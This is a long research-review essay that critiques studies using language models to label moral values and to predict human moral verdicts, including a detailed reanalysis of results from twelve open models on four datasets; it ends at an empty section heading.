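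Both annotators found that the morals people wrote were more likely than the models' to express no value, so the texts probably do differ. One person wrote "Fate takes strange paths", which is hard to connect to anything on Schwartz's list. For the same novel, GPT-4o wrote that selfless love and sacrifice matter more than survival. But the true difference may be smaller than the figures suggest, because the models were told to write morals that reflect values important in the reader's culture. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's work.

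Both annotators labelled the same sentences, so the difference between the two columns comes from the annotators. GPT-4o found no value in about 211 of the human-written morals and Gemini in about 28, so there were at least 183 in which Gemini found a value and GPT-4o did not. One of the morals they disagreed about warns that internal conflict can bring down a civilisation. Gemini labelled it as expressing tradition, and GPT-4o did not. There are no human labels to show whether Gemini invented values or GPT-4o missed them. Either way, a figure such as "35.9% of morals express no value" depends on the annotator as much as on the morals.

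Wu and Piper report that the two models agreed on 85.3% of all the individual labels. High agreement is easy to reach because most labels are "absent". An annotator that never found any value would agree with GPT-4o on about 92% of the labels for human-written morals. The two models also ranked the values similarly by how often they appeared (a rank correlation of 0.867), which is better evidence of agreement. Wu and Piper suggest that the models differ mainly in how much evidence they need before they mark a value as present.

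Such a difference matters less when a study compares two sets of texts using the same annotator, because some of the error cancels out. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the options that people and models chose in dilemmas into 16 value classes. When they added two compromise or reframed options to each dilemma, the largest shift in people's choices was 5.8 percentage points, towards wisdom. The error cancels only if Claude has the same bias when labelling wisdom in the old options and the new ones. That is uncertain, because GPT-5 wrote nearly half of the new options, and models may state values more explicitly than people do.

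In a value-augmented prompt, every value the model names becomes part of its reasoning, so errors do not cancel out. Even a modest error rate for each value adds up over a whole list. Suppose a model wrongly names each of ten values in 10% of the texts that do not express it, and that the errors are independent. If a text expresses none of the ten, the chance that the model names none is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. It therefore names at least one value in 65% of such texts, and would do so more often with a longer list.

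| False-positive rate for each value | 5 values | 10 values | 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 62% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 86% |

In Joan's story, eight of the ten values are absent, so at the 10% rate the chance of at least one spurious value is 57%.

Real errors are probably not independent, since a vague text may receive several false values while a plain one receives none. If all ten errors always occurred on the same texts, only 10% of empty texts would be affected, but each would receive all ten values. The average would still be one spurious value per empty text, as with independent errors.

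A test with questionnaires fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues had a model label the items of three surveys. Psychologists had written each item to measure a single value or moral dimension. The model always found the intended one but often added others.

| Survey | Dimensions on the list | Items with extra dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | 5 | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Morality as cooperation | 7 | 12 of 42 (29%) |
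| Schwartz's values | 10 | 17 of 40 (43%) |

One item in the Schwartz survey describes a man who likes to be curious and to understand all sorts of things. It is meant to measure self-direction, but the model also labelled it as stimulation. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra labels to the questionnaires, because writing an item about only one value gets harder when there are more values to avoid. That is plausible for this item, since many readers would connect curiosity with novelty. But the model's errors could also produce a similar increase in extra labels as the number of values grows. If it wrongly added each unintended value about 4 to 6% of the time, independently of the others, the proportions would be close to those in the table.

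### Allowing the answer "none"

Some prompts almost guarantee spurious values. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, created 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps, with two possible actions at each step. Three models had to choose the most relevant value for each action, could not answer "none", and had to give the two actions in a pair different values. Under these rules, if Joan's going to her brother is labelled benevolence, helping her neighbour Pete must get a different label, although it is also benevolent. In the prompt's own example, a host insists that a dinner guest eat quickly, which the guest finds repugnant. The guest's refusal is labelled "sanctity", which a reader who was free to answer "none" might well not choose.

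Other prompts allow "none" as an answer without mentioning it. The models that labelled the story morals could have put a 0 next to all ten values, but the prompt introduced every text as "morality-related", which suggests that there is something to find. The question in the prompt for Joan's story, which values are at stake, also suggests that some are. Chakraborty and colleagues' template goes further by having the model discuss the whole list.

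Chen and colleagues used a more explicit prompt for two other datasets. For each of Schwartz's values, the model chose "yes" (the value would lead a person to act this way), "no" (it would stop them) or "unrelated". DeepSeek-V3 gave the right label for 64% of the scenarios in one of the datasets. This score is not comparable with the others in this section, because the model also had to decide whether each value would encourage or prevent the action.

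A direct test would give a model the same texts with both kinds of instruction, including texts in which people had found no value, and count the spurious labels. None of these studies reports such a test. The closest is a wording check by Chen and colleagues, who asked whether each foundation "is relevant in the text" instead of whether the "morality-related text" involves it. This changed the AUC scores by at most 0.01. But AUC only measures whether the model tends to give higher probabilities to texts that express a foundation than to texts that do not. It would have stayed the same even if the new wording had made the model mark twice as many texts, as long as the model ranked them in the same order.

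Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to list "none of these" as a possible answer. This takes almost no effort, though it could lead a model to overlook values that are present but faint. If a model answered "none" for Joan's story, for example, it would have no values to weigh.

Another remedy is to require more evidence before accepting a value. Chen and colleagues did this for 2,436 descriptions of life in different societies, in which most of the moral categories were rare. They accepted a category only in the 5% of texts where the model gave it the highest probability. But this fixed share meant accepting fairness in about 122 texts when only seven were about it, so at least 115 of the fairness labels had to be wrong.

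Taking a majority vote among several models can also reduce false positives. If three models each have a 10% false-positive rate and make independent errors, the majority wrongly names a given value only 2.8% of the time. With ten values, the chance of finding at least one in a text that contains none falls from 65% to 25%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because models learn from similar text and probably share many of their mistakes. Voting also cannot help when the prompt forces every model to name a value.

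Training on human ratings addresses the problem more directly, since a model can learn how readily people see a value in a text. In *Whose Values?*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 600 posts raised its correlation with individual raters from 0.165 to 0.294. Fine-tuning would probably reduce spurious values more if the training set included many posts in which people saw no values.

### Why people approve most labels

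People usually accept a model's labels when asked to check them. Wu and colleagues recruited 12 graduate students to review the labels for 120 of their dilemmas, with three students per dilemma. The students approved 80.3% of the labels from moral foundations theory and 83.5% of those from Schwartz's theory. These figures are much more encouraging than the weak agreement between people who rated posts on X.

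But approving a label is easier than producing one. Suppose three of Schwartz's values could each reasonably describe why Joan goes to see her brother. Two people who each pick one of the three at random will choose the same value only a third of the time. If they are shown any of the three and asked whether it fits, both will say yes. A suggested label can also influence how people read the text, because they know what to look for. The expert who sided with the models in Skorski and Landowska's study may have had the same advantage.

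The wording of the check made approval even easier. The instructions asked the students whether a value was the most appropriate of the ten, but they could answer only that the behaviour "aligns with" the value or does not. Many actions align with a value that is not the main reason for them. Including some deliberately wrong labels would have shown how readily the students said yes.

The check also provides little evidence about spurious values in ordinary texts. GPT-4o wrote every scenario as a dilemma between conflicting values, so every scenario contained values to find. The students also did not have to look for values that the models had missed. Even under these favourable conditions, the students rejected about one label in six for Schwartz's values and one in five for the moral foundations.

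It is also somewhat unclear how the labels were chosen. Wu and colleagues report that a label stood if at least two of the three models chose it, and that people decided the roughly forty cases, out of 33,020 actions, in which all three disagreed. But in the dilemma whose labels they print as an example, all three models chose different values for two of the ten actions, which would be surprising if such disagreement were that rare. For another action, two models chose care and GPT-4o-mini chose liberty, yet the final label is liberty. This may be because paired actions must have different values, and the other action in that pair was already labelled "care".

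## From a ranking of values to a verdict

Two people can find the same values in Joan's story and still disagree about whether she did wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben both see benevolence, which favours visiting her brother, and conformity, which favours keeping her promise to Pete. They also agree on how strongly each value supports or opposes what she did. They differ only in how much each value matters to them, which a list of relevant values doesn't show.

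A weighted sum makes the disagreement exact. Each value gets a weight for its importance and a score from −1 to +1 for how far it opposes or supports the act:

total = sum of (weight × support) over all the values

If the total is positive, the act is acceptable. Suppose benevolence supports Joan's act at +0.6, because the visit helps her brother but lets Pete down, and conformity opposes it at −0.8.

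| | Weight of benevolence | Weight of conformity | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 − 0.32 = +0.04 | Acceptable |
| Ben | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.33 − 0.36 = −0.03 | Not acceptable |

Moving 0.05 of weight from one value to the other reverses the verdict. The verdict changes when benevolence has a weight of about 0.57, not 0.5, because conformity counts against the act more strongly than benevolence counts for it. Anna and Ben reach opposite verdicts even though they rank the values in the same order. They would both give the same answer to a prompt that asks only which value matters most.

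In a case this close, a value that doesn't belong on the list can also decide the outcome. If Ben's list wrongly included hedonism because Joan avoids an afternoon of carrying boxes, a weight of 0.05 and full support would raise his total from −0.03 to +0.02.

The usual value-augmented prompt doesn't assign weights to the values or give a rule for combining them. The model discusses the values and then gives a verdict, so it could call benevolence the most important value and still answer "not acceptable" without breaking any instruction. This freedom can help because a weighted sum treats each value separately, whereas many people would give Joan less credit for kindness because she lied to make time for it. But with a weighted sum, a reader can see which weight produced the verdict and change that weight.

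### Relevance and valence in Value Kaleidoscope

Sorensen and colleagues built a system with an explicit rule of this kind. They used their dataset to train a model called Kaleido, which separately predicts a value's relevance and its valence. Relevance is whether the value bears on the act. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and economic well-being is not. Valence is whether the value supports the act, opposes it or could do either depending on the context.

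A value's relevance and valence can change independently. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rates consent as relevant, but consent could support or oppose the kiss. If the description adds that Marco doesn't agree, consent opposes the kiss. If it adds instead that Marco is sick, health becomes relevant and opposes the kiss.

Kaleido produces both answers as probabilities, which Sorensen and colleagues combine into a verdict on the act:

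V(act) = sum of R(value, act) × V(value, act)

Here R is relevance and V is valence. Users can also leave out any value by giving it a weight of zero. Without training on the verdicts, the rule was 77.9% accurate on scenarios from ETHICS and 75.4% on a set called Moral Stories, where always giving the most common answer would score about 50%. On two other sets it beat that baseline by less than two percentage points. The ETHICS result is weak evidence of how the rule handles close cases, because that dataset leaves them out.

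The rule uses relevance as the weight, but a relevant value is not necessarily an important one. Benevolence and conformity both clearly bear on Joan's case, so both should have a relevance close to 1 for both Anna and Ben. Kaleido's training also gives it little information about importance. Its examples of relevant values were those GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and the irrelevant ones came from other situations, so the score mostly estimates whether GPT-4 would have mentioned the value. When Sorensen and colleagues had 18 people judge the relevance of each of 700 values, rights and duties, the share who called an item relevant correlated only weakly with the score (0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size).

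If the weights are similar, the number of entries on each side can decide the verdict. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido lists one consideration in favour, efficiency, and six against. Three are about obeying rules (rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws), and the other three are about safety. The system removes entries that are too similar in wording or meaning, but it kept all six, so the two objections count as six.

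The rule is more useful for finding cases where priorities matter. Sorensen and colleagues measured the entropy of its output, which is high when no verdict is clearly more probable than the others. In a set of 1,367 moral scenarios, entropy helped predict which ones the dataset's creators had classed as highly ambiguous. From a high score for Joan's case, a researcher could infer that people may disagree about it, but not which side a given person would take.

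Chakraborty and colleagues' test on this dataset has the same gap. Each item concerns a single value, so a model can label every item correctly without weighing two values against each other.

### Whether models choose by the values they state

When the weighing is left to the model, a verdict that matches the stated values may have come from those values, or the model may have reached the verdict from the story and then chosen values that fit it. When a reasoning mode is on, larger models change the ethical theory they name more often than they change the verdict, which hints at the second explanation. Three studies have compared what models state with what they choose.

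*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons and choices within each answer. Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas under three prompts: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, and one that asked for a moral philosopher's answer. A language model then sorted more than 600 answers into the six stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which begins with avoiding punishment and ends with universal principles. The stage of the reasoning was associated with the choice of action (Cramér's V = 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often argued from high principles and chose actions that Kasat and colleagues consider typical of lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling".

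Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The dilemma itself could explain both the reasons and the choice. Almost all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and almost all followed it in the dilemma about a doctor telling the truth. The evidence of decoupling is also open to doubt, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and people at the same stage can choose differently. For example, someone can have a principled argument for keeping a promise. Stages are also much coarser than rankings of values. 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, and two answers in the same stage could rank benevolence and conformity in opposite orders.

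In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values that language models state with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and paired each setting with 56 values from Schwartz's work. A language model wrote two actions for each pair, one expressing the value and one rejecting it, for a total of 14,784 actions. For each pair, seven models then rated their agreement with the value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. The rating and the choice conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs.

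The F1 scores look much worse, from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, with about 0.3 expected by chance. This is because Shen and colleagues calculate F1 for the "disagree" answers only, and the models agreed with most values. The conflict rates look better than they should, because if a model answered "agree" four-fifths of the time in two unrelated tasks, 68% of the pairs would still match. The observed match rate was 81% to 86%.

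A conflict between a value and an action need not be incoherent either. In one of the printed examples, a model agrees with loyalty but chooses to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagrees with them, instead of supporting them "in every instance". Many loyal people would do the same. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) has a clearer case, from decisions about medical care. Models held a patient responsible but chose at random between patients. Their reasoning acknowledged the responsibility and also appealed to fairness, so fairness had outweighed responsibility, at least according to the reasons they gave.

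Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. They used these to make 15,000 questions with four options, each expressing a different value. Ten models and 47 people answered such questions and a standard questionnaire about their values. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted the values they chose in the questions, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. These correlations compare profiles of only ten values, so the difference between them means little.

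The models' average profile of choices correlated 0.99 with the average human profile. A profile only records how often each value is chosen overall, so this match doesn't show that the models can predict human judgements in specific cases. Two people could each choose benevolence in 30% of cases and never choose it in the same case. Individuals varied widely, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −0.79 to 0.98, while the models' choices were almost identical to each other. A model that relies on its own priorities may therefore predict average choices well but a particular person's choices badly.

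A second experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to a value-augmented prompt. They named one of the four values and asked four models to pick the option that best fitted it. The models did so 88.7% of the time, and accuracy varied little between values. When the prompt instead asked the models to answer as someone who strongly holds the value, accuracy fell. It fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9 points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as resistance to role-play. It could also be good judgement, since a person who cares a great deal about achievement has other values and won't always choose the most ambitious option. A value supplied in the prompt can still strongly influence the choice, at least when each option was written to express a single value.

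None of the three studies scores models on predicting a particular person's verdict on a particular case. A model can be consistent and still predict verdicts badly. For example, a model that always puts honesty first and always condemns lying will be wrong whenever people excuse a lie. Another model might give poor reasons and still predict the majority's verdict, because it learned from text in which people judge similar cases.

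### Changing the ranking while the case stays the same

A causal test would show whether the ranking matters. A researcher would:

1. have a model name the values in Joan's story, rank them and give a verdict;
2. remove the verdict and reverse the ranking, so that "benevolence matters most" becomes "conformity matters most", with the reasons changed to match;
3. leave the story and the list of values as they were, and have the model write a new verdict.

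If reversing the ranking changes the answer from "acceptable" to "not acceptable" in most cases, the verdict depends on the ranking. If the answer rarely changes, the model is basing its verdict on something else, probably the story. The researcher would also need to reword the ranking without changing its order, to see how often any edit changes the answer. The test would work best on cases where the top two values clearly favour different verdicts, because when both favour the same one, reversing them gives no reason to expect a different answer.

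Reversing two values in the ranking might affect more than their order. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned roles to two small models by changing details such as the job and personality in the prompt. On average, 14.6 of 17 measured values changed in one model and 7.7 in the other. A role contains much more information than a ranking, so reversing two values should have a smaller effect, but this is worth checking.

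The closest published experiment on moral cases appears to be in *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. Experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for each of two possible actions in 30 cases. The researchers then replaced three models' own reasoning with these arguments. GPT-oss-120b switched its choice 80.7% of the time when the argument favoured the other action, but only 2.0% of the time when it favoured the action the model had already chosen.

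So the text before a verdict can largely determine it. But the researchers replaced the whole argument, including any conclusion, so the model could have followed the conclusion and ignored the values. Reversing a ranking is a much smaller edit, and a model might well overlook the change.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) made small edits of this kind in tasks without moral content. In one task, which has the same structure as the sum for Joan's case, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted statements true or false and adding up the points. In another, it checks a claim by answering a few yes-or-no questions. The researchers changed some of the marks or answers, kept the original chemistry answer or claim, and asked for a new result. The table averages their figures for twelve open models.

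| | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Result fits the model's own checklist | 63% | 70% |
| Result fits the edited checklist | 58% | 55% |
| Both | 46% | 46% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first row to the last. That comparison overstates how often models ignore an edit, because an error in adding up either set of points also counts as a failure. Comparing the first two rows is fairer. In chemistry grading, the models followed the edited checklist almost as often as their own, but in fact-checking they followed it clearly less often. The largest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, scored 83% before and after the edit in chemistry but fell from 45% to 12% in fact-checking.

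This is probably because a model can often judge a claim from what it already knows, but needs the checklist to work out a grade. Moral judgement seems more like fact-checking, because a model can reach a verdict on Joan from the story alone. Reversing the ranking might therefore have less effect than editing a grade. This is a guess, because the models had their reasoning mode off and the tasks didn't involve moral judgement.

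Two other experiments suggest that naming a value has some effect of its own. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) puts models under pressure to act against their own judgement, and compares the effect of thinking about what is at stake with that of a non-moral task of the same length. Thinking about the stakes reduced violations to 30% of their level after the non-moral task in Llama 3.1, and to 72% in OLMo 3. In OLMo 3, naming the norm alone produced about a third of the effect, but the estimate is imprecise (0.18 to 0.64) and the model rarely finished its reasoning within the length limit.

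Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, changed the models' internal activity instead of their text. They compared activity during answers that expressed a value with activity during answers that did not, then added the difference while a model answered new questions. This changed its scores on Schwartz's questionnaires, so internal representations of values influence answers. The representations were partly different when the prompt told a model to hold a value. The part specific to prompting also made models follow instructions more closely in unrelated tasks, such as translation. A value in a prompt may therefore work partly as an instruction, so more verdicts could follow a ranking without better predicting what people think.

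A researcher who wants the weights to determine the verdict can have a program calculate it instead of the model. When Somov and colleagues had models pass the checklist to an external program that calculated the result, the gap between the first and last rows almost disappeared in most of their tests. Telling the models more firmly to trust the checklist had mixed effects. In Qwen3 8B, the share of cases that fitted both checklists rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. For Joan's case, the model could supply a weight and a support score for each value, and a program could add them up. This would guarantee that the verdict follows from the weights, but the model could still supply weights that produce the verdict it would have given anyway.

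## Results from twelve open models on four datasets

Naming values could make a model's predictions more accurate even if its verdict doesn't follow from them. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by giving twelve models four kinds of prompt on each of their four datasets. The models clearly did better when the prompt asked for reasoning, but telling them to reason about values hardly improved their predictions further.

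### Models, test sets and prompts

All twelve models have downloadable weights and between 3 billion and 123 billion parameters. Four are LLaMA models from Meta, three are from the French company Mistral, two are Qwen models from Alibaba, two are Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is Microsoft's Phi-4. They date from 2023 to early 2025, so all are much weaker than current models. They received no training for the tests, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

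The temperature was 0.7, as in the search for the best pair, and answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues report one score for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and mention no repeat runs.

The test sets differ greatly in size, so some scores are much more precise than others. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 63% on 148 items, that is √(0.63 × 0.37/148), or about 4 percentage points.

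| Dataset | Test items | What the model predicts | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 18,387 | Whether a given value supports or opposes an action | 0.3 points |
| ETHICS (deontology) | 3,536 | Whether an excuse or a duty is reasonable | 0.8 points |
| UniMoral | 582 | Which of two actions one annotator chose | 2.0 points |
| Rule-breaking vignettes | 148 | Whether most people would permit an exception | 4.0 points |

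The first prompt is label-only. The second, plain reasoning, has the model write its reasoning before its answer. The third, the value-augmented prompt, combines Schwartz's ten values with care ethics.

The fourth prompt, called first-principles reasoning, contains no list of values. It tells the model to break the scenario into fundamental truths, examine how they bear on the question, and draw a conclusion from principles rather than assumptions. In Joan's case, the truths might be that she promised to help Pete, that she is not ill and that her brother is unhappy. Chakraborty and colleagues picked this prompt because it had the highest average score of the six reasoning strategies they tried on two of the smaller models. The other five were to go through the scenario step by step, weigh risks and benefits, take the view of each person affected, imagine alternative versions of the scenario,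 or trace the consequences.

### How much each prompt gained

Chakraborty and colleagues report average gains over the label-only prompt of 3.6 percentage points for plain reasoning, 3.7 for Schwartz's values with care ethics, and 7.3 for first-principles reasoning. These figures come from a regression that allows for differences between models and datasets. Their appendix also lists all 192 accuracies, so readers can work out the averages themselves.

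| Mean accuracy of the twelve models (%) | Label only | Plain reasoning | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Rule-breaking vignettes | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS (deontology) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |
| All four | 62.4 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| Gain over label only | | 3.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

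Every model took every test with every prompt, so a regression of this kind should give exactly the differences between the averages. The published gains are up to 0.2 points higher than those differences, which suggests that the regression used slightly different data, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

Plain reasoning, without any values in the prompt, gained 3.4 points, about nine-tenths of the gain from the value-augmented prompt. The value framework, with its ten definitions, ethical theory and second round of analysis, added another 0.3 points, or 0.1 according to the regression.

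Plain reasoning also helped more consistently than value-augmented prompting. It beat the label-only prompt in 47 of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, while the value-augmented prompt did so in 41. The exception for plain reasoning was the smaller Qwen model on the vignettes, which lost 0.7 points.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explicit moral structure "consistently improves accuracy". This is fair if the comparison is with the label-only prompt, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the values from the effect of reasoning. They also take their regression, which explains 92% of the variance in accuracy, as confirmation that the structure of the prompt is central. But the 92% includes differences between models and between datasets. In the printed accuracies, the choice of prompt accounts for only about 13% of the variance, while the choice of model and dataset accounts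 for about 61%.

### Values against plain reasoning, model by model

The value-augmented prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points over plain reasoning. Comparing each model's accuracy with the two prompts shows that the values helped in some cases and hurt in others.

| Model | Value Kaleidoscope | UniMoral | Vignettes | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | +3.8 | −1.6 | +4.3 | +2.6 |
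| LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) | −1.7 | −1.0 | +1.4 | +6.1 |
| LLaMA-2 (13 billion) | +2.4 | +5.2 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3 (70 billion) | −0.3 | +0.5 | +4.2 | +7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.8 | +4.1 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) | +3.8 | +1.4 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | −0.3 | +1.9 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | −1.0 | +1.6 | −2.8 | −6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | −2.9 | +1.6 | +4.0 | −7.9 |
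| Olmo-7B | +3.3 | +0.4 | +3.1 | −6.1 |
| Olmo-32B | −5.2 | +1.7 | +1.5 | −6.2 |
| Phi-4 (15 billion) | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −6.9 |
| Total | +6.9 | +16.3 | +18.0 | −24.9 |
| Mean (total ÷ 12) | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| Better, worse, tied | 6, 6, 0 | 10, 2, 0 | 9, 2, 1 | 4, 8, 0 |

The value-augmented prompt did better in 29 of the table's 48 pairs, worse in 18 and equally well in one. The four totals add up to 16.3 points, an average gain of 0.34 points per pair.

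Chance could easily produce this result. The 48 differences vary so much that their mean has a standard error of about 0.5 points, which is larger than the mean itself. If the two prompts were equally good and each result were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 18 would occur about one time in seven. The true uncertainty is greater because all twelve models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent.

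The average effect also depends on which datasets are included. Without ETHICS, the value-augmented prompt would lead by 1.1 points. The most consistent result is on UniMoral, where ten of the twelve models improved. UniMoral is also the dataset in which the model predicts a particular person's choice, and the printed cases include that person's self-description. A list of values might help a model connect "I love my family and cherish fairness" with a choice between two actions, though the experiment can't show whether this happened.

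The effect also varied by model family. Averaged over the four datasets, the value-augmented prompt improved the accuracy of all four LLaMA models, by between 1.2 and 2.9 points, but lowered that of both Qwen models. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest in their appendix that value systems benefit families with stronger abstract reasoning, and name Qwen as an example, although Qwen's average accuracy fell in their own results.

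The vignette results need particular caution because a program that always refuses the exception would be 60.8% accurate. With the label-only prompt, only three of the twelve models beat that figure, and the average across all twelve was below it. Six models beat it with plain reasoning, eight with the value-augmented prompt and all twelve with first-principles reasoning. The models' macro-F1 scores were well above the 37.8 that such a program would get, so they were not simply refusing every time, but most of them were poor at predicting which exceptions people would allow.

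Accuracy can also hide a decline in performance. With the value-augmented prompt, LLaMA-3.1's accuracy on the vignettes rose from 65.5% to 66.9%, but its macro-F1 fell from 64.7 to 54.6. The model became much worse at predicting one of the two answers, and its accuracy rose slightly only because the other answer is more common.

### Why values might hurt on a test of rules

On ETHICS, eight models did worse with the value-augmented prompt than with plain reasoning, seven of them by more than two points. The test set has 3,536 items, so losses of six or seven points are too large to be sampling noise. The smaller Qwen, both Olmo models and Phi-4 also did worse with the value-augmented prompt than with a prompt that asked for no reasoning.

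This may be because Hendrycks and colleagues left out cases on which people disagreed, while the value-augmented template tells the model to discuss conflicts and dilemmas. When a case has one obvious answer, a model that follows the template has to look for a conflict that most people don't see.

Schwartz's list makes such conflicts easy to find. For example, it is plainly a bad excuse to say that you don't walk your dog because the neighbours don't walk theirs. But the prompt defines conformity as adhering to social norms and expectations, and what the neighbours do could be taken for a norm. Self-direction, which the prompt defines as valuing independence, could support refusing almost any request. A model that goes through the list will find some support for the excuse and may give it too much weight.

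The other half of the test, on the duties that come with a role, has a similar problem. It would be kind for a high-school teacher to cook dinner for their students, so benevolence and care ethics both seem to favour it. But the question is whether the teacher has a duty to do it, and the answer is no. Values describe what is good to pursue, which is often more than a role requires.

Care ethics may itself be a bad match because it centres on relationships rather than rules. Moral foundations paired with deontology scored only 0.4 points below the best pair. If that pair did well on ETHICS, the ethical theory would be the likely cause of the losses. If it did badly, the list of values or the long template would be a more likely cause. Chakraborty and colleagues average each pair's results across the four datasets, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

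The instruction to answer as the person who acted could also matter, because a model that takes the side of the person making an excuse may judge the excuse too kindly. This is hard to check, because Chakraborty and colleagues print their full templates only for Value Kaleidoscope and say the others have the same general structure. None of these explanations applies to every model. LLaMA-3.3 gained 7.1 points on ETHICS from the value-augmented prompt and scored slightly higher with it than with first-principles reasoning.

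The ETHICS scoring is also more lenient than the original. Hendrycks and colleagues grouped related examples and gave credit only if the model got the whole group right. Random guessing scored 6.3% on this measure, which is what groups of four would give (½⁴). Chakraborty and colleagues score each example separately. Their best result is Mistral Large's 76.4%, with first-principles reasoning. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 34% of groups (0.764⁴), but errors within a group are probably related, so the true figure could be higher. ALBERT-xxlarge, a much smaller model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the dataset in 2020, scored 37.2% on the group measure.

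### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment never tests a list of values by itself, so the gain of 0.3 points is the combined effect of the list, the ethical theory, the role-play and the second round of analysis. The list could have raised the score by two points and the second round lowered it by almost as much, or the reverse.

The second round can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as one of the printed answers shows. LLaMA-3.2 had to judge whether the preservation of life supports diverting a runaway trolley, which would save a group of people but kill one. After going through Schwartz's values, it answered "Support", which is the gold label. It then analysed the case again through care ethics and changed its answer to "Oppose".

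The prompts also differ in length. A placebo prompt, with the same length and number of steps but a list unrelated to morality, could separate the effect of length from that of content. *Encoding Values* (2025) included placebo prompts in a study of 2,800 answers from four models. Prompts that described a moral framework brought the answers closer to that framework and improved their quality as judged by a language model, while the placebos did not. So the content of a moral prompt can matter. But the study did not measure whether the answers matched people's verdicts, and a model can follow a framework without predicting anyone's judgement.

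On Value Kaleidoscope, even the label-only prompt names the value in question, so the comparison is not between a prompt with values and one without. Schwartz's ten values add considerations that don't affect the correct answer.

The plain-reasoning prompt was also at a disadvantage on this dataset, because it asks for a verdict on the action and the gold label is about the value. In Chakraborty and colleagues' opening example, the action is turning down a job offer at the last minute, the value is the right to work, and the gold label is "Support". With plain reasoning, LLaMA-3.1's response acknowledged that the right to work includes the freedom to choose a job, but its answer was "Oppose" because a late refusal lets the employer down. That is a sensible verdict on the action. The value-augmented prompt asks about the value, so some of its 0.6-point lead on Value Kaleidoscope may come from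 a question that matches the gold label.

In the same example, the model seems to have linked the action to the wrong value. With the value-augmented prompt, its answer was correct, but its explanation included the claim that turning down the job at the last minute may reflect concern for colleagues or the hiring team. Most readers would probably see a lack of concern. Chakraborty and colleagues present the case as evidence that values help, although this model was less accurate on the whole dataset with the values (68.7%) than with plain reasoning (70.4%).

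The 148 vignettes are too few to support conclusions about small differences. The 1.5-point lead on them is well below the standard error of a single score, and averaging over twelve models doesn't solve the problem, because all the models saw the same vignettes. The wording of a prompt can also make a larger difference. Jin and colleagues tried four wordings of their MoralCoT prompt on these vignettes, and its accuracy varied by about 4.4 points around the average.

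Some of the printed scores are hard to explain. In a test with two possible answers, macro-F1 can't be higher than accuracy if every response counts as one of the two. Eight of the 144 pairs of scores break this rule. LLaMA-3.2 with the value-augmented prompt, for instance, has an accuracy of 57.8 and a macro-F1 of 59.8 on Value Kaleidoscope. Responses without a readable label could cause this, because they can lower accuracy more than F1. Eleven of the 48 accuracies on the vignettes are also impossible for a single run on 148 items. For example, 84 correct answers would give 56.8% and 85 would give 57.4%, but the table has 57.2%. Chakraborty and colleagues may have left out some responses or averaged several runs.

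The handling of unreadable responses could affect the comparison. The value-augmented prompt produces the longest answers, so these are the most likely to reach the 2,048-token limit before the final label. They also contain an earlier label in the same wording, which a program could extract instead of the final one. Even a few such cases could change a lead of 0.3 points.

### The prompt that did best

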